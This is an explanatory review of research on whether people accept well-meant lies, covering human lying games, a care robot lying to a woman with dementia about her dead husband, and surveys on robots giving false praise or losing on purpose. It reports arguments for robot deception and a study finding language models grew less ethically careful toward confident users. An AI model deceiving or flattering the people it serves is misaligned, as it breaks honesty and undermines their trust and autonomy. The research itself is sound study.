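# Public acceptance of well-meant lies told by robots and AI assistants

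## What well-meant lies are and how people judge them between humans

A well-meant lie is a false statement that someone makes for another person's good. For example, a guest might praise a dull dinner, or a doctor might give a dying patient a brighter prognosis than the scans support. People generally say they value honesty, yet they often tell such lies and tend to forgive others who do. Robots and AI assistants now face the same situations when they answer patients' questions, comment on users' writing and deal with other people on a user's behalf. Researchers have therefore begun to study whether the public tolerates these lies from machines too. They take most of their concepts from research on lies between humans, and they compare machines with human liars.

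Researchers disagree somewhat about how common kind lies are. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, cite research in which adults lied in roughly a fifth of their everyday social interactions, and they take most of those lies to be kind. Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, a doctoral dissertation in management, instead cites diary research in which people reported telling more lies for their own sake than for others.

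### The kinds of lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone will believe it. Lupoli gives the example of a man who tells his mother that he phoned his brother on his birthday. He did phone, but he has forgotten the call and thinks he is making it up. He has lied to his mother, even though what she now believes is true.

Deception is a wider term than lying. It means causing a false belief on purpose, whether by a lie or by misleading words, silence or behaviour. When Bill Clinton told an interviewer that "there is no sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, the statement was true because the relationship had already ended, but it misled many listeners.

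A prosocial lie is a lie meant to benefit someone else. The target is the person being lied to, and the beneficiary is the person or organisation the liar wants to help. The target and the beneficiary may be the same person. A white lie is a low-stakes lie told to be polite or to spare someone's feelings. A paternalistic lie is meant for the target's own good, based on the liar's guess about what that is.

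In one of Lupoli's examples, Bob gives a poor presentation at work, and his colleague Joe has to say how it went. Small changes to the story turn Joe's answer into different kinds of lie, which helps to distinguish them.

| What Joe does | Target | Beneficiary | Who decides what is good for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Bob in passing that it went fine, to be polite (white lie) | Bob | Bob | Joe, though little hangs on it |
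| Tells Bob it went fine because he thinks the truth would crush him (paternalistic lie) | Bob | Bob, if Joe has guessed right | Joe |
| Tells Bob it went fine because Bob asked beforehand for nothing but encouragement (prosocial lie with little or no paternalism) | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| Tells their manager it went fine, to protect Bob (prosocial lie with a separate target) | The manager | Bob | Nobody: the manager's good plays no part |
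| Tells Bob, truthfully, that the room was full, so that Bob will think it went well (deception without a lie) | Bob | Bob | Joe |

The types of well-meant lies are not sharply separated. For Lupoli, a lie is less paternalistic the better the liar knows the target's wishes. Levine, writing alone in *Chicago Booth Review*, also considers timing. She suggests that most people would say the lie benefits Bob if he can no longer improve the talk or learn anything from the truth.

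All these definitions depend on what the liar intends, so a lie that ends up doing harm can still be prosocial. A professor who exaggerates a student's abilities in a reference out of concern for the student has told a prosocial lie, even if the student then gets a job he can't do and loses it.

### When the liar is a machine

A machine usually acts on behalf of a user or employer, called its principal, which makes it harder to say whose lie it is when the machine lies. More than twenty years ago, the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that artificial liars were a natural development in societies where people and software agents interact. He distinguished three cases, which *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) summarises.

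- The machine deceives for its principal. A scheduling assistant, on its owner's orders, tells a caller that the owner is abroad. The owner is deceiving the caller through the machine.
- The machine deceives on its own initiative. Nobody ordered the false statement; the machine selected it as a means to some goal.
- The machine deceives its principal. A fitness coach overstates its own user's progress to keep the user going.

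These cases can overlap. In the stories that Sarkadi and colleagues wrote for their survey, an AI agent decides by itself to deceive, and its principal (the user it serves) benefits. A home robot could also decide by itself to mislead its principal. Paternalism is most likely when the principal is the one deceived, because the machine or its designer has to guess what is good for that person.

### Who will tell a helpful lie

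Economists have used small sums of money to study people's willingness to lie, and they define "white lie" by its payoffs rather than by politeness or hurt feelings. *White Lies* (Erat and Gneezy, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of white lie. An altruistic white lie helps the other person at the liar's expense. A Pareto white lie leaves both better off. It is named after the Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

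Whether people tell a lie that helps someone else depends heavily on whether they gain or lose by it themselves. Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues (2015), in *Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?*, ran an online experiment with 1,212 people in the United States. Participants learned whether they were in group 1 or group 2 and then reported the number. A true report earned the participant and a partner 10 cents each. In one version, a false report raised both payments to 15 cents, and 83% of participants lied. In the other, a false report cut the liar's payment to 9 cents and raised the partner's to 30 cents, and only 23% lied. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues report that Erat and Gneezy's corresponding figures were 76% and 43%.

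People who refuse to tell a lie that would help everyone are harder to explain. Erat and Gneezy found many of them and concluded that some people have a pure aversion to lying, whatever the consequences. But in many of these games the partner hears the message and then makes a choice, so a sender who expects disbelief might tell the truth for tactical reasons. Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues ruled this out by giving the partner nothing to decide, and 17% still told a truth that cost both sides money. In a second game, those truth-tellers gave away more of their own money than the liars did, or cooperated more often, so indifference to the partner is an unlikely motive.

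*Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (2021), a review by Cartwright, Xue and Brown, lists 13 experiments on the subject. Ten found an aversion to such lies. The review counts the Biziou-van-Pol experiment, in which 83% of participants lied, among the three that did not. A minority seems to stay honest even when a lie would hurt nobody, and the size of that minority depends on the game.

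### What a kind lie does to trust

Levine and Schweitzer (2014) found in *Are liars ethical?* that people saw prosocial liars as more moral than people who told the truth. Their 2015 experiments tested whether people would trust such liars afterwards.

In the first stage of the basic design, a "sender" saw that a coin had landed on heads and reported the result to a "receiver", who then had to name the side. An honest report would most likely leave the sender with $2 and the receiver with nothing. A false report would most likely leave the sender with $1.75 and the receiver with $1. The receiver knew none of this until after choosing. In the second stage, the participant held $1 and could keep it or pass it to the sender. If passed, the dollar grew to $3, and the sender could keep it all or return half. Passing the money relies on the sender's goodwill, and Levine and Schweitzer use it to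 measure benevolence-based trust, the trust that someone wishes you well.

Their experiments varied who gained from the lie and what kind of trust the participant had to show. The table gives the share of participants who trusted the partner.

| What the participant knew or experienced | Participants | Trusted a liar | Trusted a truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's lie favoured the participant and cost the partner money | 121 | 56% | 32% |
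| The partner's lie favoured a stranger and cost the partner money | 257 | 39% | 21% |
| The partner's lie favoured a stranger and cost the partner nothing, or paid | 293 | 63% | 37% |
| The partner had told four helpful lies; the participant could pass money | 262 | 57% | 40% |
| The partner had told four helpful lies; the participant could rely on the partner's word | 195 | 37% | 57% |

The comparison in the first four rows unfairly favours liars because honesty in these games was unkind: the truth-teller left the other person with little or nothing, and in most versions did so for gain. Levine and Schweitzer therefore ran a version with 312 participants in which honesty could also be generous. In that version, 48% trusted a generous liar and 47% a generous truth-teller, compared with 24% for a selfish liar and 26% for a selfish truth-teller. Generosity increased trust, and lying made no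 detectable difference. In a further experiment with 974 people, 69% trusted a generous partner, 25% a selfish one, and 47% a partner whose choice they didn't know. These results suggest that kindness breeds this sort of trust and that a lie need not spoil it, which is a fairer summary than "deception breeds trust", the phrase in the paper's subtitle.

The last row of the table concerns integrity-based trust, the trust that someone is honest and keeps to principles. Levine and Schweitzer tested it with a new game in which the partner reports whether the sum of money in a jar is odd or even, and earns most from a false report that the participant believes. The participant can either check the report and receive a sure $1, or rely on it and receive $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Relying on the report pays more on average only when the chance that it is true exceeds two in three.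 After a history of helpful lies, 37% of participants relied on the partner, compared with 57% after a history of honesty.

In a pilot of the same game, 31% of participants relied on the report when they had no information about their partner, which does not differ significantly from the 37% who relied on a known liar's report. Participants therefore trusted helpful liars about as much as strangers, and placed more trust in people who had told the truth when it cost them. The comparison is rough because the pilot drew on a different pool of participants. Levine makes the stronger claim in *Chicago Booth Review* that any lie, prosocial or selfish, harms integrity-based trust. The experiment supports her if liars are compared with people who have a record of honesty, but it does not show that people trust a kind liar less than a stranger.

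The difference between kinds of trust matters for machines because people want different things from them. Someone who asks an assistant for a fact or a drug dose relies on it to tell the truth, and good intentions helped that kind of trust least.

### When the liar has to guess

In all of these games the lie's benefit was clear, since a dollar is better than nothing. The benefit of most lies outside the laboratory is less clear. Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg ran seven experiments with 2,260 participants to study lies in which the liar can only assume that the target is better off.

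They kept the coin-flip set-up but made the participant the receiver and changed the prizes. In the first experiment, with 192 people, some participants learned that the sender's message had steered them towards one of two gambles, a 50% chance of $1 or a 25% chance of $2.25. A pilot group had liked the two gambles equally, so a sender who lied to move someone from one to the other was guessing at that person's taste for risk. Other participants learned that the lie had got them two lottery tickets instead of one, which anybody would want. Everyone then rated the sender's moral character on a seven-point scale.

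When the lie meant an extra ticket, liars scored 4.54 and truth-tellers 3.99, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the lie rested on a guess, truth-tellers scored higher, with 4.94 to the liars' 3.62. The researchers repeated this result with a choice between gift cards for McDonald's and Whole Foods, telling participants that the sender had no money at stake. Liars scored 3.50 and truth-tellers 5.26. When the choice was between a chance at $10 that day and a chance at $30 in three months, liars scored 3.67 and truth-tellers 5.40.

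Participants' answers pointed to three reasons why targets mind so much. They doubted that the sender had been trying to do what was best for them, they felt that the lie violated their autonomy, and they thought the sender had misjudged what they wanted. The third reason is odd, because the researchers had varied which prize went with the lie. Being lied to seemed to make people like the prize less, whichever one it was.

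A follow-up with 223 people tested that suspicion by recording each person's preference in advance. Satisfaction with the prize averaged 4.65 after a lie and 5.49 after the truth, and lying lowered it just as much among people who got the prize they preferred. Getting the preferred prize still affected satisfaction more than honesty did.

Explaining a well-meant lie helps the liar only a little. In an experiment with 528 people, some senders attached a note saying they were just trying to get the receiver the outcome they thought the receiver would want. Participants could then take money from the sender's possible $10 bonus, without gaining anything themselves. They took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers. The note did not change how much they took, but it raised the liars' moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74.

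Because the coin game is unlike everyday life, the researchers also wrote everyday stories and asked 388 people to imagine themselves as the person being lied to. In one, a friend named Jill says that a restaurant's salad is her favourite dish when it is really the double cheeseburger. Jill either knows that her friend wants to lose weight or is guessing, because the two have never discussed it. Across three such stories, liars who knew the other person's wishes scored 4.54 and liars who guessed scored 3.99. The difference is in the same direction as in the games, but smaller than in most of them.

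### Norm conflicts, and the case for a robot that lies

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a good purpose can excuse a lie. Kant thought it never could. A more permissive view, which robot researchers have adopted, treats a well-meant lie as a conflict between two norms. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) describes honesty as a standing norm, which guides behaviour by default but sometimes gives way to a superseding norm. In its example, a speaker gives an insincere compliment on a new haircut to a friend who has been depressed, breaking the norm of honesty to follow the norm of supporting a friend's mental health.

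On this account, every way out of the conflict breaks some norm, so the speaker may lose trust whatever they do. Justifying the lie therefore means naming the norm that outranked honesty, and listeners can agree or disagree that it did. In a care setting, that norm might be to prevent distress, as when a robot answers a question from a person with dementia.

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the AI researcher Will Bridewell defend deceptive robots on similar grounds. As Sarkadi and colleagues present it, their argument is consequentialist, judging an act by its results. They argue that a fixed ban on deception fails to account for context, and that a robot could deceive ethically if it could reason about the effects of a false statement and the norms people apply in that setting. It would also have to distinguish prosocial goals from malicious ones. Sarkadi and colleagues add that a ban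 would leave a loophole, because a deceiver can obey the rules by relying on the target to draw a wrong conclusion unaided, which even Kant's prohibition might allow.

Sharkey and Sharkey, whom Sarkadi and colleagues also discuss, would instead judge robot deception by the harm it does to society, regardless of how much the deceiver or the beneficiary gains. In Lupoli's experiments with people, targets resented the lies even though the liars had no selfish stake. In a separate test, most people who chose to lie in the same game said they had picked the message they thought best for the receiver. A robot that reliably sorted good goals from bad would satisfy Isaac and Bridewell's condition but could still provoke the same resentment, unless it could also work out what the particular person wanted, which is much harder. Guessing may be safe enough for some norms, such as preventing serious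 injury, but often won't be for a person's diet or their appetite for bad news.

### How researchers measure acceptance

Researchers measure "acceptance" in several ways, and the results may differ, since a person might well find a lie permissible but decline to buy the machine that tells it. The simplest measure is a rating. Rosero and colleagues had participants read a short story about a robot and move a slider from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve), with zero as neutral. Sarkadi and colleagues asked how morally permissible a deception was, and asked separately about trust, responsibility and willingness to buy the deceiver's services.

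Choices such as passing a dollar, relying on a report or docking a liar's bonus are stronger evidence than ratings because something is at stake. In Levine and Schweitzer's experiment with generous and selfish partners, lying had no effect on who received the money, yet participants reported trusting liars slightly less (3.05 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale). Studies of live interaction go a step further. Participants deal with an actual robot or chatbot, and researchers record what they do after it lies. The coin games only resemble this, because the partners were absent or, in Lupoli's case, did not exist.

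Much of the evidence on machines comes from vignette studies, in which participants read a short invented story and judge what happens in it. These readers learn of the deception at once, often along with the liar's motive. The target of a successful lie knows neither, and on discovering the lie has to work out the motive alone. Lupoli and colleagues gave 206 people stories about a doctor, a financial adviser and a government official who lied. Moral ratings rose modestly, from 3.53 to 3.76, when the narrator vouched for the liar's sincere concern. Real liars have no narrator to vouch for them, and in the restaurant study a liar's own assurance of good intentions did not reliably raise the ratings.

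It is not clear that the targets of well-meant lies judge them more harshly than onlookers do. In Levine and Schweitzer's first two experiments, people who received the helpful lie and people who only heard about it both favoured the liar, with gaps of 24 and 18 percentage points. Those lies had an obvious cash benefit. The comparison is missing for paternalistic lies, because Lupoli and colleagues always made the participant the real or imagined target.

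## Lies a care robot tells to a person with dementia

Honesty can be unkind to a person with dementia. Someone who has forgotten a death may hear of it as fresh news every time a carer tells the truth. Rosero and colleagues wrote a short story to find out whether the public would let a robot lie in that position, and showed it to 169 of the 498 adults in their online study.

### The story of Maria

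Maria is an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease who has a robotic medical assistant at home. The robot mostly does household chores and can also monitor her mood and vital signs. It can answer questions, but it is designed to talk as little as possible so that she won't confuse it with her doctor or family.

Maria asks the robot when her husband, Steven, will be home. Steven died about three years ago. The robot has information that he is dead, that Maria's illness stops her from remembering his death, and that any mention of it may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores her, she will probably ask again. Calling her doctor every time she asks something isn't feasible. The robot tells Maria that her husband will be home soon.

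The details about asking again and calling the doctor rule out silence and outside help, so readers seem to face a choice between a painful truth and a kind lie. A human carer would usually have more options, such as asking Maria how she and Steven met, or talking about lunch. The story includes no such reply, and no group of readers saw a version in which the robot changed the subject or told the truth. The argument against silence is also weaker than it looks, because a promise that Steven will be home soon gives Maria a reason to ask again when he doesn't arrive.

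### What the readers thought

The readers' approval ratings averaged +22.7 on the study's scale from −100 to +100. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, was 59.4, compared with about 58 if the ratings had been distributed evenly across the scale.

With 169 readers, the average has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it is clearly above zero. But the ratings vary so widely that some readers must have disapproved, and probably quite a few did, so "people approve" is a poor description of the group. Rosero and colleagues do not report how many readers gave a rating above zero. If the ratings had followed a bell curve, the figure would be around 65%, but they did not, so that is only a rough guide.

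Readers also disagreed about whether the robot had deceived Maria. On average, they rated its behaviour 62.4 out of 100 for deceptiveness. When asked whether it was deceptive, 93 said yes, 38 said no and 38 were unsure. This disagreement is odd because the robot says something it has been told is false. Fourteen readers remarked elsewhere that the robot was following its programming or could not deceive, and others may only call a lie "deceptive" if it has a bad motive. Some may have been rating something other than the lie, since only 110 explicitly named it when Rosero and colleagues asked what behaviour they had been thinking about.

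The next question was "How would you justify what the robot did?" Sixty-four people cited preventing harm, 34 cited sparing Maria's feelings, and ten said nothing could justify it. The two popular reasons overlap. One reader in the first group wrote that Maria would probably become upset, and one in the second feared a breakdown. People who disapproved of the lie were also asked for a justification, and the story had already given them one by mentioning painful memories. The answers show that readers understood the case for the lie, but not how many agreed with it.

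In the same study, participants disapproved of a robot secretly filming a guest and of a robot pretending to feel pain. But the study's three stories differ in too many other ways to show that the type of deception caused the disapproval.

### How often human carers lie

Maria's question is common in real nursing homes. *Care That Matters*, a 2026 study of dementia care, describes a resident who had dressed to go out and asked where her husband was. He had died several years before, but a staff member told her he was at the cottage with her son. Staff said they felt forced into such lies when relatives had hidden the truth and left them to keep the story going.

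Surveys suggest that most carers lie to people with dementia at some point, a practice professionals usually call "therapeutic lying". *Robot Dilemmas* (Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey in which only 1.8% of nursing-home staff said they never lied, and an Italian one in which about one in ten nurses said so. *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (Culley, Barber and colleagues, 2013) reports that 20 of 29 psychiatrists had lied to someone who lacked mental capacity because they judged it to be in that person's interests, and that 19 had approved such lies by carers.

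Carers' support for lying to people with dementia depends on the purpose of the lie. Cantone, Attena and Pelullo (2019), in *Lying to patients with dementia*, divided Italian nurses into two groups and found that only 6.7% of one and 3.8% of the other opposed lying to prevent or reduce aggression. About half (44.6% of the first group and 51.0% of the second) opposed lying to save time on explanations.

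Surveys miss the lies that people tell without thinking. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) tried to capture these by observation in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on two dementia wards in north-east England and noted what staff said to patients. In 338 hours she recorded 250 lies by 63 people, or about three every four hours. She counted anything short of the whole truth, including jokes that both sides knew were untrue, so a stricter definition would give a lower figure. The largest category was the blatant lie, and every lie in it was spontaneous rather than part of a care plan.

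Some of the recorded lies soothed the patient and others failed. When a man asked for his dead wife, a nurse kindly told him that she hadn't seen her and would let him know when she did, and he walked away satisfied. On another occasion, two nurses told an agitated man that the doctor said he had to take his tablets, and one claimed to have taken hers already, but he still refused.

Murray and colleagues concluded that a lie's wording mattered less than the carer's manner and motive. Lies worked when the carer wanted to meet the patient's needs, sounded sincere and responded to what the patient was feeling. But the same observer judged both the motive and the result, so a lie that went well may have made the motive look better. If the conclusion is right, it poses a problem for a robot like Maria's, whose design limits conversation, because the success of lies on these wards seems to have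 depended heavily on the warmth that came with them.

### Whether the lie is needed

A kind lie may not be the best way to calm someone, even when the truth would hurt. A British team analysed 54 conversations on hospital wards and found four ways that staff respond to a patient who believes something untrue. The researchers report in Aged Care Insite that only two of the four deal well with distress. One of the four, contradicting the patient, often makes the distress worse. Another is to go along with the patient's belief, for instance by agreeing that a dead parent or spouse will visit, which is very nearly what Maria's robot does.

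Redmalm and colleagues, summarising the same research, say that the middle-ground responses eased distress. Staff either changed the subject to something else that was true or found common ground in the patient's version of events. A carer might talk about how much Maria misses Steven without saying where he is. This suggests that the two effective responses did not include outright agreement, and that the story, which seems to offer only the truth or a lie, omits the better replies.

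British charities give similar advice. The Alzheimer's Society, in *Is it okay to lie to someone with dementia?*, lists responses in order of increasing deception: telling the whole truth, looking for another meaning in what the person says, distracting them, going along with them, and lying. The Mental Health Foundation, in the report of its 2016 inquiry into truth and lying in dementia care, used the word "lies" only for blatant untruths that a carer starts. Murray and colleagues summarise its conclusion as starting with the truth and lying only as a last resort.

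Maria's case falls on both sides of the Foundation's line. She already believes that Steven is alive, so the robot did not start that falsehood, but it did add the word "soon".

### What people with dementia and their families say

For *Telling 'a good' or 'white lie'* (2020), Casey, Lynch and colleagues held focus groups in Ireland and Northern Ireland with 18 unpaid carers and 14 people with memory problems, not all of whom had a dementia diagnosis. Most participants accepted what they called a "good lie" if it spared someone distress. They wanted the liar to mean well, to know the person and to respect the family's wishes. People with memory problems added that nobody should lie to a person who was likely to notice.

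Several participants at first rejected all lies but softened as the discussion went on. Others still worried that lies would damage their trust in carers, and the thought of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable and less in control of their lives.

The carers spoke from experience. One had a mother who kept asking for her husband, who had died three years earlier. The last time the carer told her the truth, the family "had to go through the whole grieving process", so this time the carer played along. Another had "no qualms about telling a massive whopper" if it kept the mood pleasant. A third was unhappy about leading someone "further into the fog". The carers would let professionals lie too, provided the professionals knew the person and took guidance from the family. The story of Maria leaves out that condition, so readers never learn whether her family had agreed to the lie, or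 what Maria would have wanted before she became ill.

Day, James and colleagues (2011), in *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, interviewed people with dementia twice and found that they accepted lies told in the person's best interests. Their judgment depended partly on whether the person would be aware of the lie and why the carer told it. In a summary of its research for Transforming Society, one team reports that relatives who thought more about fairness, or about the effect on the relationship, judged lying more harshly. Relatives who were more concerned for the carer's own welfare were more accepting of it.

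A lie can also do harm even if no one discovers it. *Transitions to Long-Term Care for People Living with Dementia*, a 2025 study of moves into care homes, found that well-meant deception added to "social death", in which others stop treating a living person as a participant in social life. Each lie rests on the assumption that the person can't handle the truth or hold a meaningful conversation. If a robot answered most of Maria's questions with lies, she might be calm and still lose much of her remaining contact with other people's reality.

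### Whether robots should take over the practice

*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) sets out the arguments for and against. The argument in favour starts from the growing need for care. The paper cites a forecast that the number of people with dementia will rise from 57 million in 2019 to 153 million by 2050, and professional carers are already in demand. Robots could do part of the work, and a robot that fully copied a human carer would sometimes deceive. Guidance for carers already changes as the illness advances. Reminders of the date and place can help someone in the early stages, but later they may only cause distress.

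Cox and colleagues also point to research on robot pets in nursing homes. People worried that residents would mistake the pets for real animals, but most became comfortable once they had seen the pets in use. Acceptance of spoken lies might grow in the same way, though Cox and colleagues admit that the comparison is weak. Maria's robot makes a false statement about her husband, whereas a resident may decide for herself that a toy cat is alive.

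Their objections are mostly practical. A robot would have to recognise who may be deceived and when, since a lie that comforts Maria could insult someone in the early stages. A lie such as "He'll be home soon" may also stop working after a few weeks, and a robot that has to keep Maria calm would then need the freedom to invent new ones, each of which could do harm. It is unclear who would be liable if a court found such lies harmful or coercive. One company might also hold recordings of them all.

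Another objection is that carers sometimes lie to make up for a shortage of staff, and this excuse should disappear if robots relieve the shortage. Cox and colleagues find such lies harder to defend than others. They don't decide whether robots should lie, and advise only that robots should act to improve people's emotional and physical wellbeing.

Recognising whom it is acceptable to deceive seems the hardest of these problems, because everything that families and people with dementia ask for depends on knowing the person. Care staff told Redmalm and colleagues that residents have good days and bad days, and that experienced workers can tell when a resident is ready for the truth. A robot that monitors mood might detect some of this, but it would still need sound judgment about how to respond.

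Current AI models may not take enough ethical care when advising on lies to people with dementia. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four language models about fake bus stops, which some nursing homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every answer, including its own, out of seven for ethical care. Answers earned points for mentioning the deception and insisting on a decision for each individual, for example. Average scores for neutral questions were between 5.2 and 7.0. When the questioner claimed to be an experienced ward manager whose team favoured the idea, and asked for help setting it up, the averages fell to between 0.2 and 4.0.

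That fall may be partly due to the request, since someone who asks for practical help tends to get less discussion of ethics. The test also covered only one scenario, with five answers from each model to each wording. Even so, a robot that became less cautious when staff sounded confident would be a poor safeguard against lies told for the staff's convenience.

### Judging for others and judging for oneself

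The 169 people who read Maria's story judged a lie told to someone else, and the people who would hear such lies may not share their average approval. In experiments with human liars, people resented being told lies that were based on the liar's guess about their wishes. Participants in the full study were 37 years old on average, so late-stage dementia was a remote prospect for most of them.

Maria is also very unlikely to discover the lie because her illness keeps her from remembering Steven's death, so readers did not have to consider how finding out would affect her. Real patients are less predictable. One carer in the Irish groups described a stage when a relative could not fully remember that someone had died but "had a sense" of it, and a made-up story would not have helped her then.

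In 93 interviews at 13 Swedish nursing homes, Redmalm and colleagues asked staff about technology in care, including robot cats and dogs that residents often took for real animals. One assistant nurse passed on a colleague's story about a resident who was given a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident stroked it, noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. Then she realised what it was and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The story is second-hand, and the staff lied, not the robot. But it shows that a person may see through a lie and be hurt by it, even when their confusion makes the lie seem safe.

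The focus groups provide the closest evidence on what people would accept for themselves, but it is ambiguous. One participant with memory problems would want to hear about a death "at the stage that I'm at". Participants were readier to accept lies to people in late dementia than to themselves. Casey and colleagues suggest this could be "othering", in which people distance themselves from those whose condition frightens them. If so, the approval of Maria's much younger and presumably healthier readers deserves at least as much suspicion.

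A kinder reading is that the participants may have been applying one rule to everyone, including themselves, which is to tell the truth for as long as the person can take it in. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by asking people whether they would want the lie if they reached Maria's stage. Some participants recommended something similar, that families should settle the question with the person while he or she is still aware of the illness. If that wish were recorded, a robot would also have to guess much less.

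Recent research on robots has addressed that question only indirectly. Redmalm and colleagues interviewed staff. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies of how people with dementia perceive and respond to robots, most of them based on free interaction. They note that others usually decide about deception on behalf of people with dementia, and that the few studies of these people's own views mostly had them look back on it afterwards.

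## How the risk of harm changes approval: games, pills and swimming lessons

A robot that praises someone who has sorted their tablets wrongly might put them in physical danger, unlike the robot that told Maria her husband would be home soon. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Penn State tried to find out how much this difference matters to the public. They wrote four short scenarios in which a human or a robot could deceive a learner to keep them going.

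### The four situations

Two of the situations are games of Connect 4, in which players drop counters into a grid and try to line up four. The robot plays a child in one and a 70-year-old in the other. It can make weak moves on purpose and pretend they were mistakes, or let the other player cheat. Little is at stake except the fun of the game and perhaps a chance to learn how to lose.

In another situation, the robot teaches an older adult to sort their own pills. The skill makes people more independent, and sorting is good exercise for patients with Parkinson's disease. But learning it can be frustrating, and some patients refuse training because struggling embarrasses them. The robot could use false praise to keep the person practicing, but this might leave them confident in a skill they don't have.

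In the last situation, a swimming lesson, the robot tries to get a child to jump into the deep end by falsely promising to catch them. The researchers needed a dangerous task involving a child to compare with sorting pills, which young children would not normally do.

The group also varied how well the learner was doing and whether they were calm or frustrated. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023) explain that age might matter because adults have a claim to autonomy that may apply less to children. They also suggest that losing on purpose is less serious than letting a child cheat.

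Praise for badly sorted pills and a false promise to catch the child in the swimming lesson are lies, whereas a deliberately weak move in a game misleads the opponent without any statement. Because only the dangerous situations involve lies, the effect of risk is harder to isolate.

### Who took part

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports three online surveys of American adults from January and February 2023. The researchers recruited 100 people for each survey through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped those who gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. That left 86 people who judged a human deceiver in the first survey, 82 who judged a robot in the second, and 78 who judged a robot in the third after watching videos of the games and the pill sorting. The researchers didn't make a video of the swimming lesson because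 they didn't want to stage one with a real child.

Everyone judged all four situations in random order. They answered yes-or-no questions about what the person or robot should do, rated their confidence in each answer and explained their reasoning.

*What Should a Robot Do?* (Rogers, Webber and colleagues, 2024) also reports on 82 people who judged the robot, almost certainly the same 82. Both papers give the date as February 19, 2023, with 18 exclusions and an average age of 40.9, and several percentages in one follow from the counts in the other. Together the papers therefore cover 246 people, 160 of whom judged robots. An earlier survey by the same project, described in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022), asked ordinary adults and ethics experts about only the pills and the child's game.

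### How many would allow deception

The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that favoured deception. Each person gave about seven answers on the pills, four on swimming and three on each game, so these are percentages of answers, not of people.

| Situation | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming lesson, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
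| Game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Opposition to deception about pills and swimming was strong in every survey. Views on the games were much more mixed. Most answers favoured a human who deceived the other player, but answers about the robot were split almost evenly, except in the older adult's game in the text survey. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the public approves of robots losing on purpose.

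Melo Cruz and colleagues used statistical tests that treat every answer as independent, even though each person gave several. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The problem hardly affects the results for pills and swimming, where the majorities are large, but it weakens the evidence that most people favoured deception in the older adult's game, where the figure was 60%.

The researchers also conclude that people judged robots and humans similarly when they read about them in text, but the figures for the child's game suggest otherwise. When the child was calm and playing well, 69% would let a human deceive the child and 46% would let a robot do so, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

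The effect of the videos is doubtful. Acceptance of the swimming lie rose from 18% to 33% between the two robot surveys, although both groups read the same text and neither saw a video of the lesson. The videos of other situations may have influenced people, or the two groups may have differed. Either way, the smaller drop in the older adult's game, from 60% to 52%, is weak evidence that seeing the robot changed people's views, and Melo Cruz and colleagues accept that the drop could be spurious.

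Rogers and colleagues sorted the 82 people's written explanations into types. For pill sorting, 74% stressed truthfulness, and for swimming about 70% did. For the older adult's game, 39% thought deception was always fine and 32% thought it depended. The 39% were the largest group, though not a majority, as Rogers and colleagues call them. Those who thought it depended meant that the robot could play badly on purpose but could not let its opponent break the rules.

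Opinion on the child's game was almost evenly divided. After the child had made a poor move, 54% opposed losing on purpose if the child was calm, and 52% opposed it if the child was frustrated. With 82 people, the margin of error is about 11 points, so neither figure shows which side the wider public would take. Melo Cruz and colleagues list the same answers under "high performance". Both descriptions would fit a child who is playing well but makes one bad move.

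### Frustration and age

The counts that Melo Cruz and colleagues published can also be used to calculate how approval changed with the learner's mood. These are the shares of people in the text survey who would let the robot deceive.

| Situation | Calm, doing well | Frustrated, doing well | Frustrated, doing badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 16% | 23% | 12% |
| Swimming lesson, child | 39% | 15% | 11% |
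| Game, older adult | 51% | 63% | 66% |
| Game, child | 46% | 48% | 59% |

Frustration made people more willing to let the robot deceive the older adult in the game, but much less willing to let it deceive the child in the pool. Frustration also lowered support for the swimming lie when the teacher was human (from 49% to 28%) and in the third survey (from 44% to 31%). People may have thought that a calm child who was doing well would cope with the surprise, but an upset child would panic.

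Very few people mentioned the learner's mood when they explained their answers. In the text survey about the robot, nobody mentioned it for the pills and only five people did for swimming. Melo Cruz and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about mood and suggest that people may not have considered it important. But support for the swimming lie fell by more than half when the child was frustrated, so mood probably affected people's answers even though few mentioned it.

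The evidence on age is weaker than the researchers suggest. They conclude that age matters, partly because people were more willing to deceive a calm child than a calm older adult in the dangerous situations. In the text survey about the robot, 24 people would deceive only the child and five only the older adult. But the child was learning to swim and the older adult was sorting pills, so the difference could come from the task rather than their age.

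The games are a fairer test because only the opponent changes. Of nine comparisons between the child and the older adult, one met the researchers' threshold for significance. In that comparison, the opponent was frustrated but playing well, and 63% of respondents would let the robot deceive the older adult, compared with 48% for the child. This goes against the idea that people are less accepting of well-meant deception when it targets adults, because adults have autonomy, at least in a game.

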